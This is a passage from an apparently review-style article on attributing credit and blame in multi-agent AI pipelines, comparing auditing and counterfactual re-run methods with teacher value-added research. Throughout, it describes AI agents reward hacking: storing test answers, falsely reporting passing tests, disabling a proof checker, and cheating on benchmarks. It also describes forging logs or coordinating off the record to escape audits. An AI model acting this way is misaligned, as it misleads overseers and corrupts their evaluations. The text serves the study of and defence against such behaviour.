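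Arslan recommends measuring how reliable the agents' suspicions are on sample cases, then deciding whether to show them to the auditor. This is sensible if the agents' errors stay about the same, but it would fail if an agent named the right culprit in the samples and later began gaming its reports. Arslan also suggests keeping suspicions in a separate field that the auditor doesn't see, which would give some protection.

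Agents influence one another in a similar way when they judge a failure together. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a failed run to assess the failure and then vote on the culprit. When each agent made its assessment alone, the vote was more accurate than a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read one another's assessments first, they tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question one another did not recover the lost accuracy.

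### Separating cause from fault

The methods above usually look for one culprit, and most rely on the log being accurate. Du and Chen designed Audita for disputes in which there may be several culprits and the log may be unreliable. These disputes involve teams of software agents and robots whose makers, operators and insurers all have reasons to blame one another.

In Audita, each agent signs its messages with a private cryptographic key. In each message, the agent lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it intends. The system stores the messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. After an accident, the system first rules out commands whose effects did not reach the outcome. It then re-runs the incident without particular actions to see whether the accident still happens.

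Responsibility is a matter of degree:

responsibility = 1 / (actions changed + actions held fixed)

The first number counts the actions that must change together to prevent the outcome. The second counts any others that must stay as they were for the test to work. If removing one command would have prevented the accident, whoever sent that command has a responsibility of 1. If two robots each sent a command that was enough to cause a crash, both commands must be removed to prevent it, so each robot has a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike the telescoping credits described earlier, responsibilities need not add up to a fixed total. Two agents can each have a responsibility of 1 if either alone could have prevented the failure.

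Du and Chen borrow a second distinction from negligence law. An agent is to blame for an outcome only if it helped cause that outcome and breached a duty that someone declared in advance. A reviewer that follows every instruction but relies on the coder's false test results may help cause the failure without being at fault. If a reviewer skips a required check on a program that would have failed anyway, it has breached a duty but is not to blame for the failure.

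They tested Audita on teams that solved school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The researchers planted faults and compared each method's verdict with the true degrees of responsibility. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 |
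| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answer | 0.159 |

Shapley values divide a result according to each agent's average contribution across different combinations of agents. Audita does slightly better without the correct answer because seeing the answer makes it more likely to find fault with a solver that followed all its duties but still made a mistake.

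The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen defined true responsibility by the same duties and degrees that Audita uses. By that standard, a solver and the aggregator shared the blame in 138 of 145 failures, and a judge that names one culprit cannot be right about a shared failure. The judge would score better under a standard that held the solver alone responsible for its mistake. With the smallest of the three models Du and Chen tried, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

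Audita's strength lies more in signed records and re-runs than in reading a log. It had no advantage on the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run. It named the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, while the three judge formats using the same model did so in 41.3 to 51.1 percent. Its step accuracy of 32.1 percent was within the judges' range.

Du and Chen also simulated accidents in a facility run by robots, based on the patterns in 42 public accident reports. In 300 of these accidents, nobody was at fault. Audita blamed nobody, while the model judges named a culprit in every run, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

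Arslan's auditor, by contrast, accused nobody in thousands of clean runs. The results may differ because those runs contained no failure to explain and because the two experiments used different models. In an earlier version of Arslan's test, the instructions stated that a defect existed, and the auditor accepted this in 62.3 percent of the clean, silent runs with GPT agents and 83.3 percent with Claude agents. A judge may be less likely to conclude that nobody is to blame when it starts from the premise, true or false, that something went wrong.

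Judges also overlooked agents that failed to act. In 74 simulated accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because another party never sent a required order to stop. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 percent of runs unless the researchers listed the silent party among the candidates. Audita can identify the silent party because it treats a required but missing message as a possible cause of the accident.

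### What a signed record can settle

Signatures prevent a dishonest party from rewriting the record. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy, Audita blamed an innocent agent in all 450 trials. With signatures, it rejected the forgeries and its verdicts didn't change. Deleting evidence still made a verdict less precise, but it reported a range of possible responsibility and flagged the missing evidence and who had written it.

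A signed message can still be false. If the coder signs a report of 90 passing tests, the record proves only that the coder made that claim. An insider can also use its own properly signed actions to make an innocent agent a true cause of a failure.

Du and Chen prove that their system, Audita, still protects the innocent agent in such a case, because it can never find an agent culpable if the agent's own signed conduct met its declared duties. In all 600 simulated incidents, the innocent agent had a responsibility of 1, but Audita never found it culpable. They also prove that Audita can trace the blame-shifting to a set of departures from declared good conduct that drew the innocent agent in, and can show by re-running the incident that undoing them would remove the agent's extra responsibility. A third theorem shows that destroying evidence against a guilty agent leaves a flagged gap in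 the record and cannot produce a clean acquittal.

The guarantees depend on conditions that many pipelines do not meet. One is that investigators can re-run the system exactly, with the same model weights and settings, one run at a time. Re-runs of a commercial model hosted on a company's own servers give only statistical evidence. The number of calculations also doubles with each action that might have contributed, so Audita can handle about eight such actions within a one-second limit.

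The record must also be complete. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination between agents off the record, 15.7 percent of the responsibility became invisible. This did not cause Audita to assign too much blame to any agent, but it could miss agents that had acted off the record. The proofs also assume that nobody steals a signing key.

Someone must declare the duties in advance. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts of each incident the same, 69.8 percent of the findings on culpability flipped. The Who&When and TraceElephant rules also differ in their choice of duties, but Audita requires the operator to make that choice openly. If nobody has declared that a coder may not store the answers to known tests, a coder that does so has breached no duty, however much trouble it causes the reviewer.

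Audita also treats a failure as an event at a particular moment, such as a collision or a failed test. It does not cover harm that builds up without crossing a threshold, as when each stage leaves the work slightly worse than its score suggests.

Even a complete record and well-chosen duties don't solve the problem of honest error, because a solver can follow every instruction, reason consistently and still get the wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record and the declared duties can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused the failure. The auditor would have to solve the original problem to tell an honest mistake from correct work.

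## Crediting a stage by what happens afterwards

An evaluator can wait and judge work by how it turns out, instead of scoring it at the hand-off or searching the log for mistakes. A teacher who inflates a test result then gains nothing unless the pupils also do better later. This requires later results that the teacher can influence only by teaching, which few school systems have, though the United States Air Force Academy does.

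### Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses. Introductory calculus students all follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam. Each professor marks a single question for all students, so a lenient marker can't favour one class. Students must then take courses that build on calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics, again with randomly assigned professors.

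Random assignment gives each professor students who are about as able as everyone else's, so nobody has to predict their results from an earlier baseline score that someone might have inflated. The assignment seems to have worked, since in a placebo test like Rothstein's, professors of the later courses had practically no "effect" on their students' earlier calculus results.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on their students' results in calculus and in later courses. Professors differed by similar amounts on the two measures. A professor one standard deviation above average raised calculus results by 0.052 standard deviations of student performance, which is less than one percentage point on the final mark. The corresponding figure for later courses was 0.050.

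Professors who raised calculus results tended to lower later results. The correlation between professors' ranks on the two measures was −0.68. The professor who ranked last on later results ranked seventh on calculus results and sixth in students' evaluations.

That correlation probably overstates the conflict. The ranks come from shrunken estimates, and shrinking two related estimates together can exaggerate the link between them. The model's variances and covariance imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not statistically significant. Individual ranks are also unreliable. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that a professor would have to teach about 22 classes before real differences between professors explained half the variation in calculus scores, and about 24 for later results. The academy's professors taught about seven on average.

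The pattern is clearer when professors are compared by experience. Those with more than three years of teaching had significantly worse effects on calculus results than their less experienced colleagues, and significantly better effects on later results. Students also gave higher ratings to professors who raised calculus results and lower ratings to those who raised later ones. However, these comparisons use the same shrunken estimates, so they are not independent confirmation. In a 2008 version of the study, Carrell and West reported a significant decline in later mathematics, science and engineering courses, but they also found that professors' effects varied a good deal between subjects. The study shows that a good calculus result is a poor guide to what a professor contributes later, but the evidence that raising calculus results damages later ones is weaker.

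Coaching is one possible explanation. Every professor saw the exam in advance, and newer professors may have kept closely to what it covered while experienced ones taught more broadly. Students who did well after narrow preparation may also have overestimated their ability and studied less afterwards. Or students with disappointing calculus marks may have worked harder to make up for them, which would make their professor look good later even if that professor had not taught them more. Carrell and West cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under any of them, calculus marks would be a misleading baseline for the next professors.

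### Lenient averages and lenient passes

Teachers have more discretion over grades than over scores on a common exam. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2025) followed high-school students in Los Angeles and Maryland and measured two kinds of leniency: giving higher grades on average than students' test scores and other characteristics predicted, and being unusually willing to give a pass. The table shows what happened when a student's mathematics and English teachers were, on average, one standard deviation more lenient.

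| Later result | Lenient averages | Lenient passes |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's test scores | −0.03 standard deviations | +0.01 standard deviations |
| Graduating from high school | −0.8 percentage points | +0.6 percentage points |
| Taking the SAT, a college admission test | −0.8 percentage points | +0.7 percentage points |

Lenient averages also reduced college enrolment and lowered earnings up to seven years after students should have finished high school. Lenient passes led more students to enrol in two-year colleges but fewer to complete bachelor's degrees. They may have raised earnings slightly, though that result depended on how and when the researchers measured employment.

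The contrast makes sense if grades affect strong and weak students differently. Students sure to pass have less reason to study when high grades come easily. For students close to failing, a lenient pass may prevent them from dropping out or repeating a year and let them keep learning. Consistent with this, lenient passes mainly helped students who had started high school with low grades.

Schools did not assign these students to teachers at random. The two measures of leniency passed tests of their average accuracy, but such tests can miss errors for individual teachers, as the dispute over teachers who switch schools showed. In Los Angeles the two measures had a correlation of 0.85, so few teachers there were lenient in only one way. Denning and colleagues cite a study at the US Naval Academy, which does assign students to instructors at random. In that study, students of generous graders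 tended to do worse in follow-on courses, which supports the result for lenient averages.

A district that credited teachers for their students' later results would have to choose which results to count. Lenient passes look helpful if the district counts high-school graduation and harmful if it counts bachelor's degrees. Graduation is also a poor check on grading because a teacher can raise the graduation rate just by passing more students. Scores on the next year's standardised test are harder for that teacher to influence without teaching.

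### Re-running a pipeline with a different message

With AI agents, an evaluator can replace one agent's message and run the rest of the pipeline again. This is a counterfactual re-run. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use it in a training method called C3, which defines the credit for a message as:

A = E[R | context, message] − E[R | context]

R is the reward for the team's final result, and E is its average over many runs. The context is everything the agent reads before writing. Credit is the average reward after this message minus the average reward after the messages the agent would typically write in the same context.

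C3 estimates it as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the agents, run them on a task and record everything that each one reads and writes.
2. Go back to one agent's turn and have it write several alternative messages from the same context.
3. Insert one alternative, let the later agents finish the task and note the final reward. Repeat this if the budget allows, because the later agents' output is partly random.
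4. Do the same for the other alternatives, and average the rewards for each.
5. Subtract from each alternative's average the average for the others. The difference is its credit.
6. After doing this for every agent's turn, adjust the agents to make messages with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose a reviewer writes three alternatives, and the finished program passes in three of four re-runs after the first, two after the second and one after the third. Their average rewards are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The credit for each alternative is its average reward minus the average of the other two, so the first gets 0.375, the second gets zero and the third gets −0.375.

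The usual alternative is a learned critic, a model that reads a message and predicts its value without running anything. Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic on a pair of agents that solved mathematics problems, one writing a plan and the other the solution. They used 16 new re-runs of each message as a reference. C3's ranking of four alternative plans, from four re-runs each, had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking. The critic's ranking had a correlation of 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data did not close the gap. The rankings from two separate sets of 16 re-runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score this test could measure. However, the critic was a small model, and it had to judge new messages without any re-runs, which critics are designed to avoid.

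C3 reached 82.8 percent on the MATH-500 problems, averaged over five training runs. A method that gives every message in a run the same score reached 74.5 percent, and one that uses a critic reached 69.3 percent. On three other tests, the differences between C3 and the shared-score method were small and not statistically significant. These results used a limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5 percent before training and 89.5 percent after C3, so some of the large gain under the short limit may have come from learning to finish in time. With the longer limit, C3 used 37 percent fewer training tokens than the critic method, because it regenerates only the part of each run that follows the replaced message.

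### What happens to a false hand-off score

The next table compares three things the reviewer might do when the coder reports 90 passing tests but only 60 pass. It assumes that an honest test follows the reviewer's work.

| Reviewer's action | Tests passed at the end | Value-added from the false 90 | Credit from re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough repair | 75 | −15 | +10 |
| Partial repair | 70 | −20 | +2.5 |
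| No repair | 60 | −30 | −12.5 |

Value-added penalises even the best repair, whereas re-run credit rewards it. All three actions start from the same inherited program, and the re-run calculation never uses the coder's score. The credit would therefore be the same if the coder had reported 60 or 100, as long as the reviewer's actions led to the same results.

The false report can still do harm, because a reviewer that believes 90 tests pass may look for fewer faults, which makes all of its alternatives worse. Re-runs can attribute this harm to the coder. If an honest report leads the team to 75 passing tests and a false one leads it to 65, the honest report gets a credit of 10 and the false one gets −10, and the coder gets no credit for the reported 90 itself.

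This works only if the coder sometimes reports honestly. C3 draws the alternatives from the agent's own behaviour, so if a coder always fakes its report, each fake is compared only with other fakes and the coder loses no credit for faking. For the same reason, C3's credits can't show which agent contributed most. Value-added credits add up to the pipeline's total improvement, but C3's credits at each turn average zero when every alternative gets the same number of re-runs, so a bad reviewer's best message can earn as much credit as an excellent reviewer's.

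### Two cheaper approximations

Re-runs are slow when each final result needs a long test, and expensive when it needs a paid judge. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra judgements by fitting a formula to the rewards from ordinary runs. In its simplest form, the formula gives each type of action by each agent a fixed value and adds up the values. COSAC then has the later agents continue from different actions, but uses the formula to estimate the final reward. The researchers calculate that, for 12 runs of a four-agent team with four continuations at each turn, C3 would need 192 extra reward evaluations and COSAC would need none.

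Errors in the formula cause errors in the credit. For example, returning a program untouched is the right choice only if the program is sound, but a simple sum gives that action the same value whether the program is sound or faulty. COSAC can add terms for pairs of actions, although the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the team.

In a test on ten science questions that rewarded agents for agreeing on the right answer, COSAC's average reward during training was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the shared-score method and 0.56 for C3. Chen and colleagues had found that C3 did much better than the shared-score method, but they used different tasks and models. Each team's own method did best in its comparison. Deshmukh and colleagues also ran simulated tasks in which every method could use the same number of reward evaluations. C3 used many of its evaluations on re-runs,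 so it could update the agents fewer times.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by removing an agent instead of replacing its message. Its method, CCPO, trains a thinker that suggests how to solve a problem and a solver that gives the answer. The thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the solver works alone. This needs only a small number of extra answers and checks, but it estimates the value of having a thinker, not the value of one message over another. Chen and colleagues prove that removing an agent can shift all the credits at its turn by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce this error. The shift keeps the alternatives in the right order but can make comparisons between agents inaccurate.

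CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. Results on other tests were mixed, and Li and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between single training runs. Removal also works better for a thinker than for most stages of a pipeline, because the solver can answer without the thinker's advice, but a reviewer has nothing to review if the evaluator removes the coder.

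### When re-runs give the wrong credit, or none

C3 measures a message's effect on whatever final reward the evaluator uses. If the coder's stored answers also pass the final test, the hack might lead to 100 passing tests, compared with 80 for honest programs. The hack then gets a credit of 20, no matter how many re-runs the evaluator adds.

Severe damage causes a different problem. Suppose that the final reward is 1 if a program passes all 100 tests and 0 otherwise. The coder has hidden so many faults behind stored answers that the reviewer cannot repair them all in one turn:

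| Reviewer's action | Tests passed at the end | All-or-nothing reward | Credit from that reward | Credit from tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 80 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Hasty repair | 65 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Harmful edit | 55 | 0 | 0 | −17.5 |

The reviewer is not penalized for the coder's faults, but it also learns nothing about how to repair them. Counting the tests passed makes the scores differ again, provided that the coder cannot fake those tests too. Extra re-runs help only if success is possible. If the careful repair led to a perfect program 5 percent of the time, all four re-runs would still fail in 81 percent of cases (0.95⁴).

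The coder may still get the blame it deserves. Suppose it writes four programs, and the team succeeds 60 percent of the time with three of them and never with the damaged one. The damaged program gets a credit of −0.6 and the others get 0.2 each. But if none of the four can be repaired, no agent gets credit or blame. Such ties are common even without sabotage. In the two-agent mathematics team, Chen and colleagues could not compare rankings at 174 of 500 turns, for example because every re-run in one half of the sample had the same result.

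Re-runs can also mislead if the record is incomplete. To repeat the reviewer's turn, an evaluator must restore everything that affects what follows, including files, tool results and the agents' memory. If the coder hid its hack in a separate file, as one of Hu and colleagues' source agents usually did, and the re-run restores the messages but not that file, the reviewer's alternative responses are tested on a different program from the one it inherited. C3's guarantee covers random events that the evaluator draws afresh, but not hidden conditions such as a missing file.

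An evaluator also cannot make up for missing information by studying more logs. Zhang (2026) proves in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that text records alone may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server setting is on in half of all runs but never appears in the log. An agent applies a patch exactly when the setting is on, and every run succeeds. The logs would be identical in two different cases. In the first, the patch is essential when the setting is on and harmless when it is off, so always applying it would succeed in all runs and never applying it would succeed in half. In the second, the patch is unnecessary when the setting is on and would break the program when it is off, so never applying it would succeed in all runs and always applying it would succeed in half.

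### The cost of waiting

The more stages that follow a message, the harder it usually is to see its effect in the final result. Chen and colleagues measured this by splitting the re-runs of each message in half and comparing how the first agent's alternative messages ranked in each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten.

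Random variation in the average results roughly doubled between the two-agent and ten-agent chains. The real differences between alternatives shrank much more, from a variance of 0.077 to 0.003. On those figures, each half would need about 110 re-runs of every message in the ten-agent chain to match the reliability of two re-runs in the two-agent chain. Length is not the only cause. When two agents took two turns each, the correlation was 0.46, well above that of the three-agent chain. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent merely restated the problem, so its wording may have mattered little.

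Some of the randomness is avoidable. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reused the same random draws when re-running a task with a different decision, so that luck in the later steps largely cancelled out. With separate draws, 21.7 percent of the decisions that made a noticeable difference got credit with the wrong sign, compared with 6.9 percent with shared draws. The experiment used single agents that searched a fixed collection of documents. In a team, a changed message may alter what later agents do so much that sharing the draws helps less.

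Later stages can also hide the quality of earlier work. If an excellent reviewer brings both a careful program and a sloppy one to 85 passing tests, neither program gets credit over the other, and the coder has no reason to be careful. With a weaker reviewer, the sloppy program might finish at 60 and get a credit of −25. A bad finishing agent can also hide the difference by ruining both programs. The coder's credit therefore depends on the agents that come after it, and an evaluator who replaces the reviewer has to measure that credit again. Final rewards also leave out the reviewer's extra work unless the evaluator subtracts a penalty for it.

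At the Air Force Academy, professors of the later courses affected results in those courses much more than the students' calculus professors did (the standard deviations of their effects were 0.136 and 0.050, respectively). Random assignment kept the later professors' influence from systematically favouring any calculus professor. In an ordinary school, a teacher whose pupils usually moved on to a strong colleague would get credit for that colleague's teaching.

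Judging Wysocki by her pupils' sixth-grade results would not have been enough to protect her either. Without random assignment, her district would still have had to predict those results from earlier scores. If it had used the suspect fourth-grade scores, any false points in them would have counted against her again.

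## Checks for an evaluation or reward pipeline

Evaluators can check for a suspected false baseline in several ways, which differ in the effort they take and the errors they miss. An invented example makes them easier to compare. Coder X sends all its programs to reviewer A, and coder Y sends all of its to reviewer B. Each score is the percentage of tests passed, averaged over many programs.

| | X, then A | Y, then B |
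|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at the hand-off | 90 | 70 |
| Strict test at the hand-off | 50 | 68 |
| Strict test after the review | 55 | 70 |
| Reviewer's value-added from the ordinary baseline | −35 | 0 |
| Reviewer's value-added from the strict baseline | +5 | +2 |

B looks 35 points better than A when measured from the ordinary baselines, but three points worse when measured from the strict ones. The reviewers did the same work in both calculations, but the first penalized A for the 40 points by which X's ordinary score exceeded its strict score.

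Seven checks could expose or avoid this error. Researchers have tried three of them on AI systems: strict re-scoring, clean inputs and random rewards. The earlier baseline, the placebo test and the screen for jumps and falls come from schools, so the case for using them on AI agents rests on analogy. The best evidence for random assignment also comes from education, although one experiment has used a version of it inside AI teams.

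### Testing the work again at the hand-off

The most direct check is to have someone with no stake in either agent's score run the strict test on each program as the coder delivers it. This gives the 50 and 68 in the table. New York applied the same principle in its Regents reforms when it had teachers from other schools mark the exams.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested checks at every hand-off in a pipeline that wrote financial reports. One agent extracted figures from company filings, and three others analysed them, wrote them up and reviewed the text. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. Without checks, 60.7 percent survived into the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4 percent, while checks at all three hand-offs left 16.2 percent. The first of the three checks caught 75.4 percent of the errors and the last caught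 only 10.7 percent, because by then the wrong numbers had become part of calculations and prose.

The comparison favours the early checks because they sent corrections to the next agent, whereas the final check could only detect errors, as no agent was left to fix them. The checks also compared numbers with reference values, which many pipelines don't have. A planted number does not adapt to avoid detection, whereas a coder might after enough training.

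Early checking also lowered the reports' quality score to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when the only check came at the end. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not use the correct one.

A re-test is unreliable if it shares the fault it should detect. For example, if the strict test ran inside testing software that X had altered, it might report 90 again. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, a theoretical study from 2026, compares an automated test with an independent reviewer. The test becomes unreliable when the tools it shares with the agents degrade, while the reviewer is more robust but costs more. *Maat* (2026) proposes checking each hand-off against a written contract, so that an invented discount does not become a wrong invoice. This check can catch only defects that the contract covers.

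Strict tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 percent of the programming benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since problems that models often fail are more likely to have faulty tests. Suppose the strict test wrongly rejects some of X's work, so that X scores 50 when it deserves 60. If A rewrites that work in the form the test expects, A gains up to ten points without repairing anything.

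### Avoiding the coder's score

If nobody kept a copy of the programs that X delivered, the evaluator can use a baseline from before the coders started. No tests passed at that point, so X and A together get credit for 55 points, and Y and B for 70. X cannot inflate this baseline, and the calculation needs no new tests. But it credits pairs of agents, so it reveals little about the reviewers. Y and B lead by 15 points because Y's programs were 18 points better than X's on the strict test, and A closed three points of that gap. Junior schools in England objected to an earlier baseline for a similar reason.

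Random assignment separates the reviewers from the coders. Suppose each reviewer receives half of its programs from X and half from Y, chosen at random, and that A still adds five points and B two, whoever wrote the program:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary score at the hand-off | 80 | 80 |
| Average strict score at the hand-off | 59 | 59 |
| Strict score after the review | 64 | 61 |
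| Value-added from the ordinary baseline | −16 | −19 |

Both value-added scores are still far too low, but the three-point gap between the reviewers is correct. With random assignment, the evaluator can therefore rank the reviewers fairly without knowing which coder cheated, but can't tell whether either reviewer improved the programs.

This check also requires comparing many programs. If the strict scores of individual programs have a standard deviation of 20 points, each reviewer needs about 800 programs to reduce the standard error of the gap to one point. Giving both reviewers copies of the same programs removes much of this variation. Either way, B now sees X's hacks and may learn to copy them.

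*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) randomised rewards instead of incoming work in teams of nine AI agents. Each team included identical copies of the same agent, which shared prompts and results but learned from different, randomly assigned reward signals. Comparing copies within a team removed the effect of that team's luck. Copies that learned from an estimate of their own contribution beat copies that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. This supports using randomisation to compare rewards, but does not show how well randomisation corrects for a coder that cheats.

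Even with the strict baselines, A's lead over B may come from having more faults to fix, because X's programs had more of them than Y's. Testing A on clean inputs can help settle this. The evaluator gives A a set of independently checked programs that score 68, the same as Y's. If A raises them to 73, its lead over B remains. If it raises them only to 70, the lead probably came from the extra faults.

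Hu and colleagues made this kind of swap, replacing their hacking planner with a clean one. Even when planner and coder could both revise their work after seeing test results, no coder with the clean planner produced a confirmed hack on more than 1.0 percent of problems. With the hacking planner, Llama-3.3-70B did so on 40.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 on 10.4 percent. Since only the planner changed, the difference is strong evidence that its plans caused most of the hacking.

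Clean inputs take more work than a re-test, because someone has to produce and verify them. They also don't test whether a reviewer can repair bad work, which may be the skill it needs most. A reviewer that is good at improving sound code might still miss X's stored answers.

*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) makes the comparison with fewer runs by changing several agents' instructions at once. With three agents and four possible prompts for each, testing every combination would take 64 runs per task, but CANTANTE needs four. A language model then estimates each agent's contribution from the results. On a set of programming problems, the method reached 41.9 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the best competing method, though results varied widely between its three training runs. Zehle assumes that the model assigning credit follows its instructions and has no hostile aims. An agent could still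 mislead that model with persuasive comments, much as comments justifying hacks helped them spread in Hu and colleagues' chains.

### Warning signs in the existing scores

A placebo test like Rothstein's needs only the scores that the pipeline already records. A reviewer cannot affect a program's score before receiving the program. Yet in the original example, A appears to have a 20-point effect on the ordinary score at the hand-off, because A's programs already scored 90 when they arrived, while B's scored 70. This difference shows that the reviewers did not receive comparable work.

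This result does not prove that X cheated, since an honest coder who was 20 points better than Y would produce the same result. The test can also miss cheating. After random assignment, both reviewers receive programs with an average score of 80, so the false effect disappears even though X's scores are still inflated.

Another placebo, possible in an AI pipeline but not in a school, is a reviewer that returns every program unchanged. Its value-added should be zero. With the ordinary baseline and the strict final test, this idle reviewer scores −40 on X's programs and −2 on Y's, so A's −35 is five points better than doing nothing. This check needs the same strict tests as re-scoring at the hand-off, but it also covers the rest of the calculation, such as whether the evaluator matched programs to the right reviewers. It misses the gaming if X can game the final test too, because the idle reviewer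 would then score zero.

The screen for jumps followed by falls adapts the method Jacob and Levitt used in Chicago. The scores of X's programs rise to 90 and then drop to 55 at the next stage, while Y's stay at 70. One such fall could be the reviewer's fault, so the evaluator should look for coders whose scores drop regardless of who reviews their work. The screen takes little effort to run, but it needs several reviewers and a later test that is harder to game. If A's reward depended on the ordinary test, A could hide the fall by leaving X's stored answers in place. When the pattern looks suspicious, the evaluator should run the strict test on X's work before penalising X.

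### A random-reward arm in training

When the later stage is a phase of training, developers can train a second copy with random rewards for comparison. Suppose A contributes five points on fresh programs from X before this phase and 13 after training with accurate rewards, while the copy trained with random rewards reaches ten. Then only three of A's eight extra points seem to depend on accurate rewards.

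The Qwen2.5 experiments showed that this check guards against giving accurate rewards too much credit. It usually takes several extra training runs, and it doesn't show where the other five points came from or whether the starting score was inflated.

The second copy can also help trace the source of reward hacking. If hacking increases in the copy trained with rewards from the ordinary test but not in the one trained with random rewards, that is evidence that the ordinary test's rewards caused the increase.

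### BenchShield and the scoring system

Most of these checks assume that at least one score is trustworthy. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, try to protect the system that produces the score. They divide an evaluation into six phases: setting up the task, the agent's work, the hand-off, the test, the collection of the reward, and the release of results. BenchShield then checks six conditions:

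- the agent could not see protected information, such as hidden answers;
- it could not alter anything that belongs to the test;
- only declared files crossed from the agent to the test;
- the recorded score came from the test itself;
- a crash or a skipped test did not count as a pass;
- feedback and files from earlier runs did not give anything away.

A seventh question is whether a passing result means that the agent did the intended task. This question needs judgement. Language models review the evidence for it, but they cannot change the record of the other six questions.

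Before a run, BenchShield looks for routes that an agent could use to cheat. During the run, it records whether the agent used one. It then gives one of four verdicts: the run passed its checks, a route existed but nothing shows that the agent used it, the agent tried or used a forbidden route, or the evidence is inconclusive. Separating the second verdict from the third helps protect honest agents from being blamed for badly designed tasks.

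Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on three public benchmarks. With five attempts combined, its pre-run scan found 77 to 100 percent of the complete cheating routes that human annotators had identified, and BenchJack, an earlier scanner, found 23 to 94 percent. A single BenchShield scan found 66 to 95 percent on average.

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96 percent) were correct. If the 18 inconclusive runs count as failures, its accuracy falls to 84 percent. It wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating, but never labeled a cheating run as honest. A language model given only the agent's transcript and the result was right 36 percent of the time. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the cheating runs replayed known exploits. A full check cost $5 to $10, and the part that needs no language model took less than two minutes.

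The researchers also tested how much ordinary isolation helped. For each of the first four conditions, running the test in an environment separate from the agent's closed the known cheating routes in 82 to 95 percent of vulnerable tasks. No form of isolation fixed tests that counted a crash as a pass or accepted the wrong kind of work. In one case, an agent submitted a mathematical proof whose file switched off part of the proof checker, and the isolated test rebuilt the proof as instructed and gave it full marks.

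BenchShield would help catch X's tampering, but by itself it would not divide the blame between X and A. It treats all agents in a team as one untrusted party unless the operator defines separate permissions for each role. It also requires tasks to run in a particular software framework.

### Scores that remain in doubt

Sometimes no check settles what the baseline should be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

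| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR published all three and called none of them robust. Leaving out the suspect attempts, which might seem the most neutral choice, removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

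In the two-coder example, if nobody can decide between the ordinary and strict baselines, A's value-added lies between −35 and +5, and B's between 0 and +2. B's range lies inside A's, so the evaluator should not rank them. Reporting both ranges is more honest than choosing a number for each coder, but it doesn't help someone who must give one of them a bonus now.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reduces this kind of doubt by planting opportunities to cheat and using software to detect when a model takes them. It reports how often a model cheats separately from how often it wins without cheating. Across 12 models, the average cheating rate was 17.2 percent, but how often a model cheated in one way poorly predicted how often it cheated in another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited planted software bugs in 28 percent of its trials. The rate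 of honest wins can still mislead, because models cheated more on harder tasks, so the games they played honestly may have been easier.

A training process needs a single number, so it can't use a range directly, but it can leave out the doubtful part. *VICT* (2026) describes a method that credits an agent's individual steps only when the program checking the final result provides reliable evidence about them. Otherwise, it uses only the final reward. A would then learn from the final 55 without losing 35 points for X's false score. However, A would learn less about which of its repairs helped, and it might never get detailed feedback if all of X's work is suspect.

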